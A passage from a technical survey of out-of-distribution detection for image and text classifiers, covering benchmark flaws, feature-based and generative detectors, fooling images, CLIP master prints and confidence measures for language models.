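| OOD inputs accepted at a 5% false-alarm rate | 25% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate when flagging 95% of OOD inputs | 25% | 0% |
| OOD inputs that look more familiar than the median ordinary input | 1% | 5% |
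| False-alarm rate when flagging 99% of OOD inputs | 50% | 100% |

The second detector scores much better on both versions of FPR95, with a perfect score on the version that OpenOOD uses (third row). But any threshold that caught the last 5% of the out-of-distribution inputs would also flag every ordinary input.

Pooling different kinds of input can also hide a group on which a detector fails. Lee and colleagues give an example for programs that draw boxes around objects, with equal numbers of small and large boxes. Familiar objects have an average distance score of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, and unknown objects average 2 points higher in each. With one threshold for all boxes, AUROC is 0.71 and the detector finds no unknown objects in large boxes. Comparing each box only with others of its size raises AUROC to 0.92.

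### Images chosen because a model was wrong

ImageNet-O comes closer to testing confident failures. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced it as a collection of images selected to make OOD detectors perform badly. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes how the images were selected. The researchers started from ImageNet-22K, a much larger version of ImageNet, and removed the images that belong to ImageNet-1K. They ran the rest through a ResNet-50, kept those that it confidently assigned to a known class, and picked 2,000 clear ones by hand.

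As with Borji's search, this selection partly determines how softmax confidence performs, at least on the same network. The images still show recognisable things. They are the worst cases in an existing collection, whereas a search can keep changing an image until confidence is almost 100%.

Some predictions counted as mistakes were correct because the supposedly out-of-distribution image contained an object from one of the training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of several test sets for *In or Out?* (2023). Objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes appeared in 59.5% of the images from a widely used Places set, 41.6% from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures and 20.2% from ImageNet-O, but only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from iNaturalist.

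Out-of-distribution test images that contain a known object penalise better classifiers. A vision transformer correctly recognised a roadside pole in a photograph of an empty desert road and was confident enough for the detector to accept the image, which the benchmark counts as a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 overlooked the pole, had low confidence and got credit for flagging the image. For one strong detector on a set of animal, plant and fungus photographs, more than 85% of the apparent misses contained a known object. A list of the most confident mistakes on a benchmark is therefore unreliable until someone has checked the images.

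OpenOOD's 2022 version included ImageNet-O, but the 2023 version does not. The main ImageNet test therefore no longer includes a collection of images that researchers chose because a model was confidently wrong about them.

### Two test sets checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by checking every image themselves. It has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, mostly animals and plants. Results for individual classes show failures that an average would hide. One of the best combinations, a Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer, accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often labelled "sea lion", and 84% of the donuts, which the network confused with bagels. A class with a 98% miss rate adds only about 1.5 percentage points to an average over 64 classes.

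Bitterwolf and colleagues also provide 17 "unit tests", each with 400 simple artificial images, such as plain black, white or grey pictures, which a broken or covered camera could produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the test's images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. They suggest reporting the number of failed tests instead of including the results in an average.

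On a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1K, softmax confidence flagged every black, white and grey image, while the Mahalanobis detector accepted all of them. It failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, but passed all seven tests shown for a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

These results complicate the findings of Borji's experiment, because people recognise nothing in either a black frame or coloured static, but a detector can catch one and miss the other. The unit tests also use the same images for every network, so they aren't tailored to the weaknesses of the network being tested.

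Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built ImageNet-OOD to find out whether detectors respond to new kinds of object or just to a different style of photograph. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes, taken from the same source as ImageNet-1K to keep the style similar. They removed broader and narrower versions of the known classes, such as "frozen dessert" when "ice cream" is already a class. They also removed all living things, whose categories overlap in confusing ways, and then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand.

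The table gives average AUROC over 13 networks. The lower two rows are for failure detection, where a detector should also flag ordinary photographs that the network mislabels.

| Test | Softmax confidence | Energy | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, OpenImage-O | 0.846 | 0.876 | 0.901 |
| New classes, ImageNet-OOD | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.807 |
| Failures, OpenImage-O | 0.900 | 0.885 | 0.900 |
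| Failures, ImageNet-OOD | 0.869 | 0.831 | 0.869 |

Energy scores beat softmax confidence by 0.030 on OpenImage-O but by only 0.001 on ImageNet-OOD, which suggests that much of their usual advantage comes from differences in how people collected the photographs. A photo of an ostrich also suggests this. Zooming in on the bird left its label unchanged and its softmax confidence at 98%, still higher than for 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. By energy score, the original photo ranked as more familiar than 99% of those images, and the zoomed photo as more familiar than 83.7%.

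Yang and colleagues also tried the detectors on five untrained networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about any class, so AUROC should be about 0.5. AUROC was close to 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to give blurry photographs lower familiarity scores than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs higher scores. Noise can therefore raise an image's familiarity score even when the network is untrained and nobody has searched for images that produce high confidence.

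### A classifier for apple leaves

Large benchmarks may also make detectors look better than they are on specialised tasks. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. Its accuracy, averaged over the classes, was about 93%. Shah then tested detectors on photographs of cars, textures and flowers.

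| Method | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy, no retraining | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate yes/no outputs | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy, with retraining | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |

An AUROC of 0.415 is worse than chance, so the network tended to be more confident about flowers than about apple leaves. Even on cars, which Shah had expected to be the easiest, softmax confidence and energy did no better than guessing. Their FPR95 was between 94% and 100% on all three collections.

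The flowers and cars are ordinary photographs, so both scores can fail without an adversarial attack. Shah's tests show that an AUROC of about 0.9 on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to a classifier with five similar classes. The tests cover only one base network and one task, so they do not show how common such failures are.

Replacing softmax with a separate yes/no output for each class raised AUROC on flowers from 0.415 to 0.794, without any OOD training images. With separate outputs, all the probabilities can be low at once. Retraining with the energy penalty, using 1,600 ImageNet-O images as OOD training images, did best but reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

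### Counting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together

Someone who relies on a classifier wants to avoid wrong labels, whether they come from a new kind of object or an ordinary mistake. Standard benchmarks test only whether a detector flags new kinds of object, so they count it as a false alarm when the detector flags an ordinary photograph that the classifier labels wrongly.

| Input | Standard benchmark | Failure detection |
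|---|---|---|
| Known class, right label | accept | accept |
| Known class, wrong label | accept | flag |
| New class | flag | flag |

Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jaeger and colleagues that argued for failure detection and found that newer detectors did not improve on softmax confidence. Yang and colleagues' own results agree. The largest logit, which is nearly the same score as energy, was slightly better than softmax confidence at detecting new classes (0.805 against 0.798) but worse at detecting failures (0.841 against 0.869). It ranked the new classes almost exactly as softmax confidence did, and its small gain on the standard test came from rating the network's mistakes on ImageNet photographs as more familiar than softmax confidence did.

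Softmax confidence is still hard to beat at finding ordinary mistakes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compares it with a consistency score, which measures whether the label and confidence stay the same across six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation or blur. On unaltered images, the consistency score was worse than softmax confidence at finding mistakes in every family of networks. It was better at detecting small adversarial changes, separating attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. A good result on ordinary mistakes therefore doesn't carry over to inputs designed to mislead the network.

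Failure detection also depends on which answer counts as correct. If the original labels are the standard, softmax confidence would get credit for accepting Borji's images, as it would in the full-spectrum test.

*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) adds "none of the classes" as a possible answer and computes both the error rate and expected calibration error (ECE) with that answer included. It starts from a common rule that sets the detector's threshold to reject 5% of ordinary images. Any image beyond the threshold gets the answer "none" with 100% confidence, and every other image keeps its softmax probabilities. "None" is always correct for out-of-distribution images, so the error rate on them is the share that the detector accepts.

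Their own method replaces the fixed rule with an extra logit for "none", which is fitted on ordinary images and depends on the detector's score. The model can then assign an image a probability of, say, 60% for "none" and 30% for "dog". The table shows the results when the detector uses the largest logit as its score.

| Test images | Errors, fixed rule | ECE, fixed rule | Errors, extra logit | ECE, extra logit |
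|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 25.2% | 0.062 | 25.4% | 0.056 |
| iNaturalist | 51.8% | 0.226 | 48.3% | 0.173 |
| NINCO | 77.2% | 0.403 | 75.0% | 0.370 |
| SSB-hard | 84.8% | 0.518 | 83.1% | 0.494 |

With the same classifier and rule, ECE was 0.062 on ordinary photographs and 0.403 on NINCO. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the system's confidence was reliable. The extra logit closes only a small part of the gap.

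The figures also indicate how confident the misses were. Under the fixed rule, rejected NINCO images add nothing to ECE because "none" is correct and has a confidence of 100%. Each accepted image adds its full confidence because its label is wrong. If ECE is the usual weighted average, then

average confidence on accepted images = 0.403 / 0.772 ≈ 52%

The same calculation gives an average confidence of about 61% for SSB-hard and 44% for iNaturalist. These benchmarks therefore test mostly moderate overconfidence, although confidence may be close to 100% on some of the images. On Borji's altered photographs, the average was almost 100%.

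### Results that would expose confident failures

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing results for each class as well as the average. Results should also be published for each type of input, such as photographs of new objects, plain or noisy images, ordinary adversarial examples, fooling images and photographs altered beyond recognition. In Borji's test, softmax confidence flagged 53% of house numbers and none of the altered photographs. If a test set contained 95% house numbers and 5% altered photographs, the pooled detection rate would be about 50%, which would not show that the detector had missed every altered photograph.

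A second useful figure is the share of OOD inputs with confidence above a fixed level, such as 99%. AUROC can't provide this because it depends only on how the inputs rank. Benchmarks should also report the share of ordinary photographs above the same level, because dividing all logits by a high temperature would improve the first figure just by lowering every confidence. Energy has no natural scale, so the equivalent is the share of OOD inputs that score as more familiar than the median ordinary photograph.

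If a model's confidence stays within the limit on all N randomly chosen images, it could still exceed the limit on up to about 3/N of images from the same source, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a set the size of NINCO, that is about 0.05%. The bound does not cover other sources, so a test on photographs of animals does not show that the model's confidence will stay within the limit on static.

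Images made by a search need separate treatment because they are not a random sample of anything. The useful result is the search's success rate, reported with its starting images, target and number of attempts. The number of attempts can change the conclusion entirely, as it did for the static that Gupta and colleagues evolved against AlexNet.

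## What detectors that read a network's inner layers can and cannot catch

Detectors based on a network's features have a mixed record. The Mahalanobis detector usually does worse than softmax confidence on standard benchmarks. But in Borji's main experiment, it flagged every altered photograph, while softmax confidence flagged none. What the features contain and how a detector measures distance between them help explain both results.

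### What features contain that logits do not

Each logit is a weighted sum of the features. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with ten classes there are at least 502 independent directions in which the features can change without changing any logit. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet logits, which leaves at least 1,048 such directions. A detector that uses the features can respond to these changes, which have no effect on a score based only on the logits.

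ViT-B/16 has 768 features and 1,000 logits, so its logits may preserve all the information in its features. Softmax confidence and energy still lose most of it because each reduces the logits to one number.

### Distance scaled by normal variation

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features are from the average features of each class and uses the smallest result:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

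Here z is the image's list of features and μ is the class average. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies among training images and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula becomes

distance² = sum over features of (feature − class average)² / variance of the feature

A departure therefore counts for more in a feature that normally hardly varies.

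Suppose a classifier has two features. The dog logit equals the first feature, the cat logit equals its negative, and the second feature affects neither logit. Dog photographs average 4 on the first feature and 0 on the second, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. The table gives distances from this average.

| Image | Features | Dog and cat logits | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
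| Typical dog | 5 and 0.2 | 5 and −5 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Very clear dog | 8 and 0 | 8 and −8 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Static | 5 and 1 | 5 and −5 | 1.41 | 5.02 |
| Optimised static | 14 and 0 | 14 and −14 | 10.00 | 5.00 |

The typical dog and the static have the same logits, so softmax confidence and energy cannot separate them. The static's squared Mahalanobis distance is (5 − 4)²/2² + (1 − 0)²/0.2² = 25.25, almost all of it from the second feature, which gives a distance of about 5.02. If the features follow bell curves, 5% of dog photographs lie beyond a distance of 2.45. A threshold at 2.45 would flag both static images and accept both dogs. Ordinary Euclidean distance would rank the very clear dog as less familiar than the static.

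### Nearest neighbours and ViM

The Mahalanobis detector describes each class by an average and a covariance matrix, which works poorly if the features form an irregular shape. A nearest-neighbour detector assumes no particular shape. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to the k-th closest set, where k is chosen in advance. If k is 50, an image counts as familiar when at least 50 training images have similar features.

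This requires storing about 10 GB of data for all of ImageNet's training images. Yang and colleagues, who developed CORE, found that storing less can make the detector fail. On ViT-B/16, its average AUROC was 0.778 with all the training images but only 0.448 with 1% of them. They attribute this to hubness, in which a few training images become the nearest neighbours of very many other images, so unfamiliar images can also appear close to the training data.

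ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. Yang and colleagues describe it as measuring the part of the features that the last layer ignores and combining its length with energy. In simplified form,

score = energy + α × length of the ignored part

where α puts the two quantities on a similar scale and a high score means "unfamiliar". In the example, the ignored part is the second feature. The typical dog and the static both have an energy of about −5, so with α = 5 their scores are −4 and 0. The optimised static scores −14, which makes it appear more familiar than either dog. ViM can therefore miss an image that the Mahalanobis detector catches.

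Yang and colleagues measured the following average AUROCs. On ImageNet, the feature-based detectors had access to 1% of the training images. The normalised Mahalanobis detector first scales every feature vector to the same length.

| Detector | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
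| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.811 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.815 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
| ViM | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.896 |

The plain Mahalanobis detector does worse than the energy score on three of these four networks and better on Swin-B, another vision transformer. Normalising the features raises the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on all four, so a small change in how a detector measures distance can matter as much as the choice between features and logits.

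### Why two distances gave opposite answers

The choice of distance mattered even more in Borji's experiment. The nearest-neighbour detector, which used cosine similarity, missed all the altered photographs, while the Mahalanobis detector caught them all. Both used features from the same ResNet-18, and each had a threshold that flagged about 5% of new clean photographs.

Cosine similarity measures only whether two lists of features point in the same direction:

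cosine similarity = (z · t) / (length of z × length of t)

Here t is the list of features of a training image, and a similarity of 1 means that two lists of features point in the same direction. In the example, a training photograph of a dog might have features of 1 and 0.2, which is well within the normal range. The static's features, 5 and 1, are five times as large, so the similarity is 1 and the static looks familiar. The optimised static's similarity to the dog average is also 1.

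Borji reports that the altered photographs kept a high cosine similarity to training images. His results do not show whether their feature vectors were unusually long or differed slightly from those of the training images in directions that normally hardly vary. Testing the normalised Mahalanobis detector on the same images would help distinguish these possibilities, because normalising removes differences in length but keeps differences in direction.

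The cosine detector's failure shows that whether an image's features look unusual depends on the distance measure as well as the image. Nobody can know in advance which measure will suit the next unfamiliar input. The failure does not mean that nearest-neighbour detectors are generally poor, since they did well on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD v1.5.

### A threshold set on the wrong images

Borji found that every feature-based detector he tested failed against images made with the detector in mind. The only apparent exception, a detector that used a separate covariance matrix for each class, had a false-alarm rate of 77%. He had set its threshold on the same data he used to fit it.

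A simplified calculation shows how the false-alarm rate can get so high. A covariance matrix for 512 features contains 131,328 different numbers, which the detector must estimate from the images of one class. Suppose there are 5,000 such images, as in CIFAR-10's training set, and their features follow bell curves exactly. The squared distance on these images averages about 512, and a threshold of about 562 flags 5% of them. But the matrix also fits chance patterns in these images, so new images from the same source average about 571, and the threshold would flag more than half of them.

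A single matrix shared by all ten classes can be estimated from 50,000 images, and the same calculation then gives a false-alarm rate of only about 7%. The 77% figure therefore mainly shows the risk of detectors that estimate many numbers from little data. With a threshold set on separate images, Borji's class-by-class detector had a false-alarm rate of 4% and caught 95% of the ordinary altered photographs.

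### Images that match a photograph inside the network

Even a correctly set threshold can't separate an unrecognisable image from a real photograph if both have the same features. Feather and colleagues came close to this with images made from noise to match the activity that a photograph produces at a chosen layer. They call these images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart.

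A metamer was kept only if, on three measures, the match was far better than for random pairs of training images, and if the network gave the metamer the photograph's label. Each layer computes its output from the previous one, so the later layers match as well.

In the human test, participants saw each image, then a patch of noise, and then answered. They recognised metamers from early layers much better than those from late layers, which were nearly unrecognisable. Their wrong answers to the late-layer metamers showed no reliable pattern, whereas people tended to agree with each other about the evolved fooling images.

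The drop occurred in all ten image networks, including five pretrained on larger collections. It also occurred in two speech networks, when 20 listeners had to pick each word from a list of 793. Some changes to training or network design made late-layer metamers easier to recognise, but in every network tested these metamers were still much harder to recognise than natural images and sounds.

If a metamer's features were identical to the photograph's, every score computed from them would also be identical. Actual metamers match closely but not exactly, so these scores should barely separate them from photographs. The Mahalanobis detector might still separate some of them, because it magnifies small differences in features that hardly vary. In the two-feature example, a difference of 0.8 in the second feature raised the distance from 1.12 to 5.02. Feather and colleagues' experiment does not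 show how often this would happen.

The limit applies to the matched layer and those after it. Earlier layers generally respond differently to the metamer and the photograph, so a detector that uses them could in principle tell the two apart. Matching an early layer instead would not easily produce an unrecognisable image that evades this detector, because the resulting metamers tend to look like the original photograph.

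Earlier layers are difficult to use in practice. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests of layer-by-layer energies, the AUROC for the images that differed most from CIFAR-10 was 0.912 with the logits and 0.960 with the best hidden layer for each test collection. But choosing that layer required seeing the results first. Three ways of combining all the layers without this hindsight scored between 0.862 and 0.890, worse than the logits alone.

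No single layer was best for every kind of image. Some early layers were good at detecting blurred or noisy photographs, while later ones tended to be better at detecting new kinds of object. A Mahalanobis detector that combined features from several layers had an AUROC of 0.992 on handwritten digits but only 0.525 on textures. In these tests, neither this detector nor the layer energies were tried on metamers.

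### Unfamiliar objects with familiar features

Ordinary photographs of new objects can also produce features similar to those of familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of test photographs correctly. They then used dogs as the unfamiliar class. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. Training required the network to separate cats from airplanes and trucks, which it could do without learning what separates a dog from a cat.

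This example is meant to show that feature-based detectors measure whether an image's features are far from those seen in training, which is different from whether the image comes from another source. It extends the objection that logit-based detectors treat uncertainty about the label as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

In tests on ImageNet networks, uncertainty scores separated photographs with several valid labels from the new objects in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Detection of striped textures was close to chance. Across 14 ImageNet networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

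Li and colleagues estimated how much better a feature-based detector could do by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of familiar images from those of a particular unfamiliar collection. They then tested it on new images from both. A real detector has no examples from the unfamiliar collection to train on, but even with them the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder collections. The researchers call the remaining gap, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible.

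That term is too strong. A linear classifier separates two groups with a flat boundary, but if unfamiliar images surround the familiar ones, a curved boundary like those the Mahalanobis detector draws could do better. The oracle is still good evidence that many unfamiliar images have features similar to those of familiar ones, but some detector might be able to use the remaining differences.

In a second test, Li and colleagues addressed features that carry no useful information for a given comparison. They reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combinations, choosing the number that worked best for each unfamiliar collection. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but the combinations that helped with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of animals and plants. So a network can contain the information needed to detect an input without giving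 the detector a way to select it.

### Whether common remedies help

Combining features with logits should help if the two fail on different images. Li and colleagues tested ViM and a simple sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores. The sum improved detection of textures for some networks, but neither method was consistently better than its components on the other collections. CORE outperformed both of its components in all five combinations of network and dataset. This is evidence that combining scores can help on benchmarks, but it doesn't address the example of the cats and dogs, where features and logits both lack the necessary information.

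Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain about a collection of outside images. In Li and colleagues' test, it improved detection of most new kinds of object but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outside photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on photographs of known classes from other collections or with added noise and blur. Earlier tests had mostly measured accuracy on ordinary test images, where it fell only slightly. Someone who expects blurry images may therefore prefer a network that labels them correctly to one that flags them.

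An extra class for "anything else" had a similar limitation. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to porcupines.

Detectors often use disagreement among an ensemble of networks to measure uncertainty about the right weights. Li and colleagues argue that this uncertainty would disappear with unlimited training data, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested the idea with a network whose last layer had a distribution of weights instead of fixed ones. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection became worse, approaching the result for fixed weights.

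This test does not cover ensembles of separately trained networks. The theoretical argument also assumes that enough familiar data would determine a network's weights, but such data only constrain its responses to familiar inputs. Two networks could agree on every photograph of a cat or a truck and still disagree on static. Disagreement can therefore still be useful, though the networks may not disagree on the inputs that matter.

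Larger networks trained on more data improve detection, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on images from the internet, lowered FPR95 from 77.4% to 56.2% for softmax confidence and from 77.8% to 46.9% for energy scores. Even with the largest network, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, and existing detectors did worse.

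Some apparent gains from scale may come from earlier training on the test objects. Among 54 networks, AUROC jumped for several pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy hardly changed. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already been trained on the supposedly new objects.

Li and colleagues' evidence supports the conclusion that detectors using classifiers trained only on familiar classes cannot be reliable for every new input, because nothing in training makes the network separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. These detectors can still be useful for particular inputs, as the Mahalanobis detector was for Borji's images on ResNet-18. Li and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that this approach to detection is wrong and that small changes to the score cannot fix it.

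### Models of the images themselves

A generative model does not depend on class labels. It learns how likely images are under the training distribution, and a detector can flag images with a low likelihood. But in 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, including Glow, gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs, so such a detector can miss them.

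*Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.046 for likelihood when CIFAR-10 counts as familiar and house numbers as unfamiliar. With the labels swapped, the same model scores 0.954. Both scores arise because the model assigns house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

One explanation is that these models learn mostly how neighbouring pixels relate to each other and much less about the objects in an image. But likelihood would be an imperfect detector even if the model were exact. Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones are drawn from a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is 0.855. A model wrongly centred far below zero would give larger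 numbers lower likelihoods and reach 0.921.

Li and colleagues use this example to show that a better model of familiar data can be a worse detector. What the detector needs is the ratio

likelihood under the unfamiliar source / likelihood under the familiar source

A model trained only on familiar data provides only the denominator. The same conflict appeared in the features of a ResNet-50, where making the Mahalanobis detector's covariance matrix less accurate steadily improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images.

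Likelihood can also depend on distinctions that do not matter. If a collection has equally many dogs and cats but 1,000 breeds of dog and only ten of cat, each dog breed is on average 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the breeds would assign an ordinary dog a much lower likelihood than an ordinary cat, even though breed is irrelevant to detecting animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

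Later work replaced plain likelihood with other scores. Likelihood ratios compare an image's likelihood under two models. Typicality tests, such as the two-sided test for normalising flows, look for unusually high or low values. They did not fix the problem in the *Geometry over Density* comparison, where one such method had an AUROC of 0.040 on house numbers. Li and colleagues also point out that typicality depends on the property measured. Compared with lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, a list of all zeros has a typical average but a very untypical vector length.

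DiffPath, a 2024 detector, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It adds different amounts of noise to an image and measures how the model's predictions of that noise change. In the same comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, DiffPath reached an AUROC of 0.910 on house numbers and 0.923 on textures, but only 0.590 on CIFAR-100 photographs. Generative models therefore don't inherently fail on house numbers, though new objects in photographs similar to the familiar ones remain difficult.

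A better image generator is not necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, scoring each image by the model's error in predicting the noise added to it. This worked reasonably well on photographs of animals and plants but failed badly on textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them, so a low error did not mean that an image resembled the training data.

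Generative detectors might work better on photographs altered like Borji's, because his search raises a classifier's confidence without trying to raise the image's likelihood. The comparisons described here used photographs, digits and textures, so they don't show how often detectors catch such altered images.

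## Whether language and vision-language models show the same failure

Text classifiers' confidence can also stay high on inputs that make no sense to people. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by deleting words from questions until almost nothing was left.

### Questions cut down to one word

Their program measures how much each word supports the model's answer:

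importance of a word = confidence with the word − confidence without it

It removes the least important word, recalculates, and repeats as long as the answer stays the same. Carter and colleagues later removed pixels from photographs in a similar way.

One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", came with a short paragraph explaining that Tesla had used an investment from Astor to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. The model picked "Colorado Springs experiments" from the paragraph with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the model picked the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

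A question can become unanswerable well before that point. Another paragraph described where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The program removed "Broncos" first. Nobody could then tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence in where its answer starts rose from 0.90 to 0.92. It was 0.93 when the question had been cut to "Where did practice Super?"

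Feng and colleagues tested people on three tasks, with 200 inputs per task that the model had got right. One group of crowd workers saw the full inputs and another saw the shortened ones. The last column gives people's scores on inputs shortened again after the researchers retrained the models.

| Task | Full input | Shortened input | Shortened input, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
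| Questions about an image | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| Sentence pairs, second follows from first | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| Sentence pairs, second contradicts first | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Sentence pairs, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the first row, where they measure overlap with the correct answer. The models were right on every shortened input only because the program did not allow their answers to change.

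These inputs are less extreme than coloured static. The program shortened only the question or the second sentence, so the model still had the whole paragraph, image or first sentence and could make a plausible guess. The remaining words may also have been useful evidence. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened sentence pairs to a model of a different design, it gave the same answer to 81.3% of them, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Altered ImageNet photographs transferred far less well between models.

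The models were retrained to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers when given shortened inputs, much as outlier exposure trains models on outside images. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The program could now shorten questions about a paragraph only to an average of 5.0 words, compared with 2.3 before. It cut the Tesla question to "spend Astor money on?", for which the model's confidence was 0.52. Retraining on inputs with randomly deleted words did not help. The gain was small for sentence pairs, which the program could still cut to an average of 2.2 words.

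### Images that match many captions

CLIP, the image-text model that Borji used as a stand-in for people, has no fixed list of labels. It converts an image and a caption into one list of numbers each and compares the lists' directions using cosine similarity. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each class, multiplies each caption's similarity to the image by a fixed number (about 100 in the released models) and applies softmax to the results, which serve as logits.

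The simplest way to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images with CLIP is to write captions for the familiar classes only and flag an image if its highest caption probability is low. This is the softmax confidence detector with captions in place of trained outputs. The energy score can be computed from the same scaled image-caption similarities that the softmax uses.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for single images that match many captions at once. One search started with a random image and repeatedly adjusted it to increase its similarity to whichever of ten famous paintings' titles it matched least. The final image was unrecognisable, but its similarity to every title was 0.54 or 0.55, compared with only 0.27 to 0.33 between the real paintings and their own titles.

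Freiberger and colleagues report similarities rather than softmax confidence or energy. Multiplying these similarities by 100 and treating the ten titles as the classes gives rough values for both.

| Image | Highest similarity to a title | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mona Lisa* | 0.32 | above 99.99% | −32 |
| Random noise | 0.18 | 78% | −18 |
| Fooling image | 0.55 | 18% | −57 |

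Softmax confidence would flag the fooling image, because the image matches ten titles equally well. The energy score would miss it, ranking it as far more familiar than any of the paintings. Random noise has an energy score that marks it as unfamiliar, but softmax confidence misses it because the probability for "Mona Lisa" is 78%.

The low softmax confidence depends on the list of captions. The fooling image had a similarity of only 0.24 to the caption "Random noise image". If the list contained only that caption and the title of the *Mona Lisa*, their logits would be 24 and 55 respectively, and the softmax would give the *Mona Lisa* a probability of almost 1. Adding a caption for "none of these" is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

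The researchers optimised another image for 25 ImageNet classes. It scored higher than 99.9% of the real photographs of those classes, and higher than an average of 87% of the photographs in the other 975 classes. If someone added such an image to a searchable collection, it would appear near the top of the results for many unrelated searches.

Freiberger and colleagues trace the weakness to a gap between CLIP's image embeddings and its caption embeddings. Even a well-matched pair usually reaches a similarity of only about 0.3, which leaves room for an artificial image to score higher. Shifting the two sets of embeddings towards each other reduced the 99.9% figure to 3.2%, but a new search against the shifted model raised it to 63.2%. They also trained a separate network to recognise altered photographs from one of their search methods, and it was right 99% of the time on test images from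 that same method.

### Three kinds of confidence in a written answer

A generative language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. "Confidence" can then mean three different things:

- token probability, the softmax probability of the tokens in the answer;
- stated confidence, a figure such as "95%" that the model writes when someone asks for one;
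- agreement, the share of repeated answers to the same question that have the same meaning.

Token probability is closest to a classifier's softmax confidence, but it also depends on wording. A model may give nearly all its probability to answers that mean Paris, but split it between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Researchers often avoid this by asking for a single letter from a list of options. Agreement between repeated answers doesn't depend on wording, because answers with the same meaning are counted together. If eight of ten answers are Paris, the confidence is 80%.

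Müller and colleagues compared these measures on science questions. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values and was unrelated to accuracy in instruction-tuned models. Of the four methods they tested on long answers, only agreement was well calibrated.

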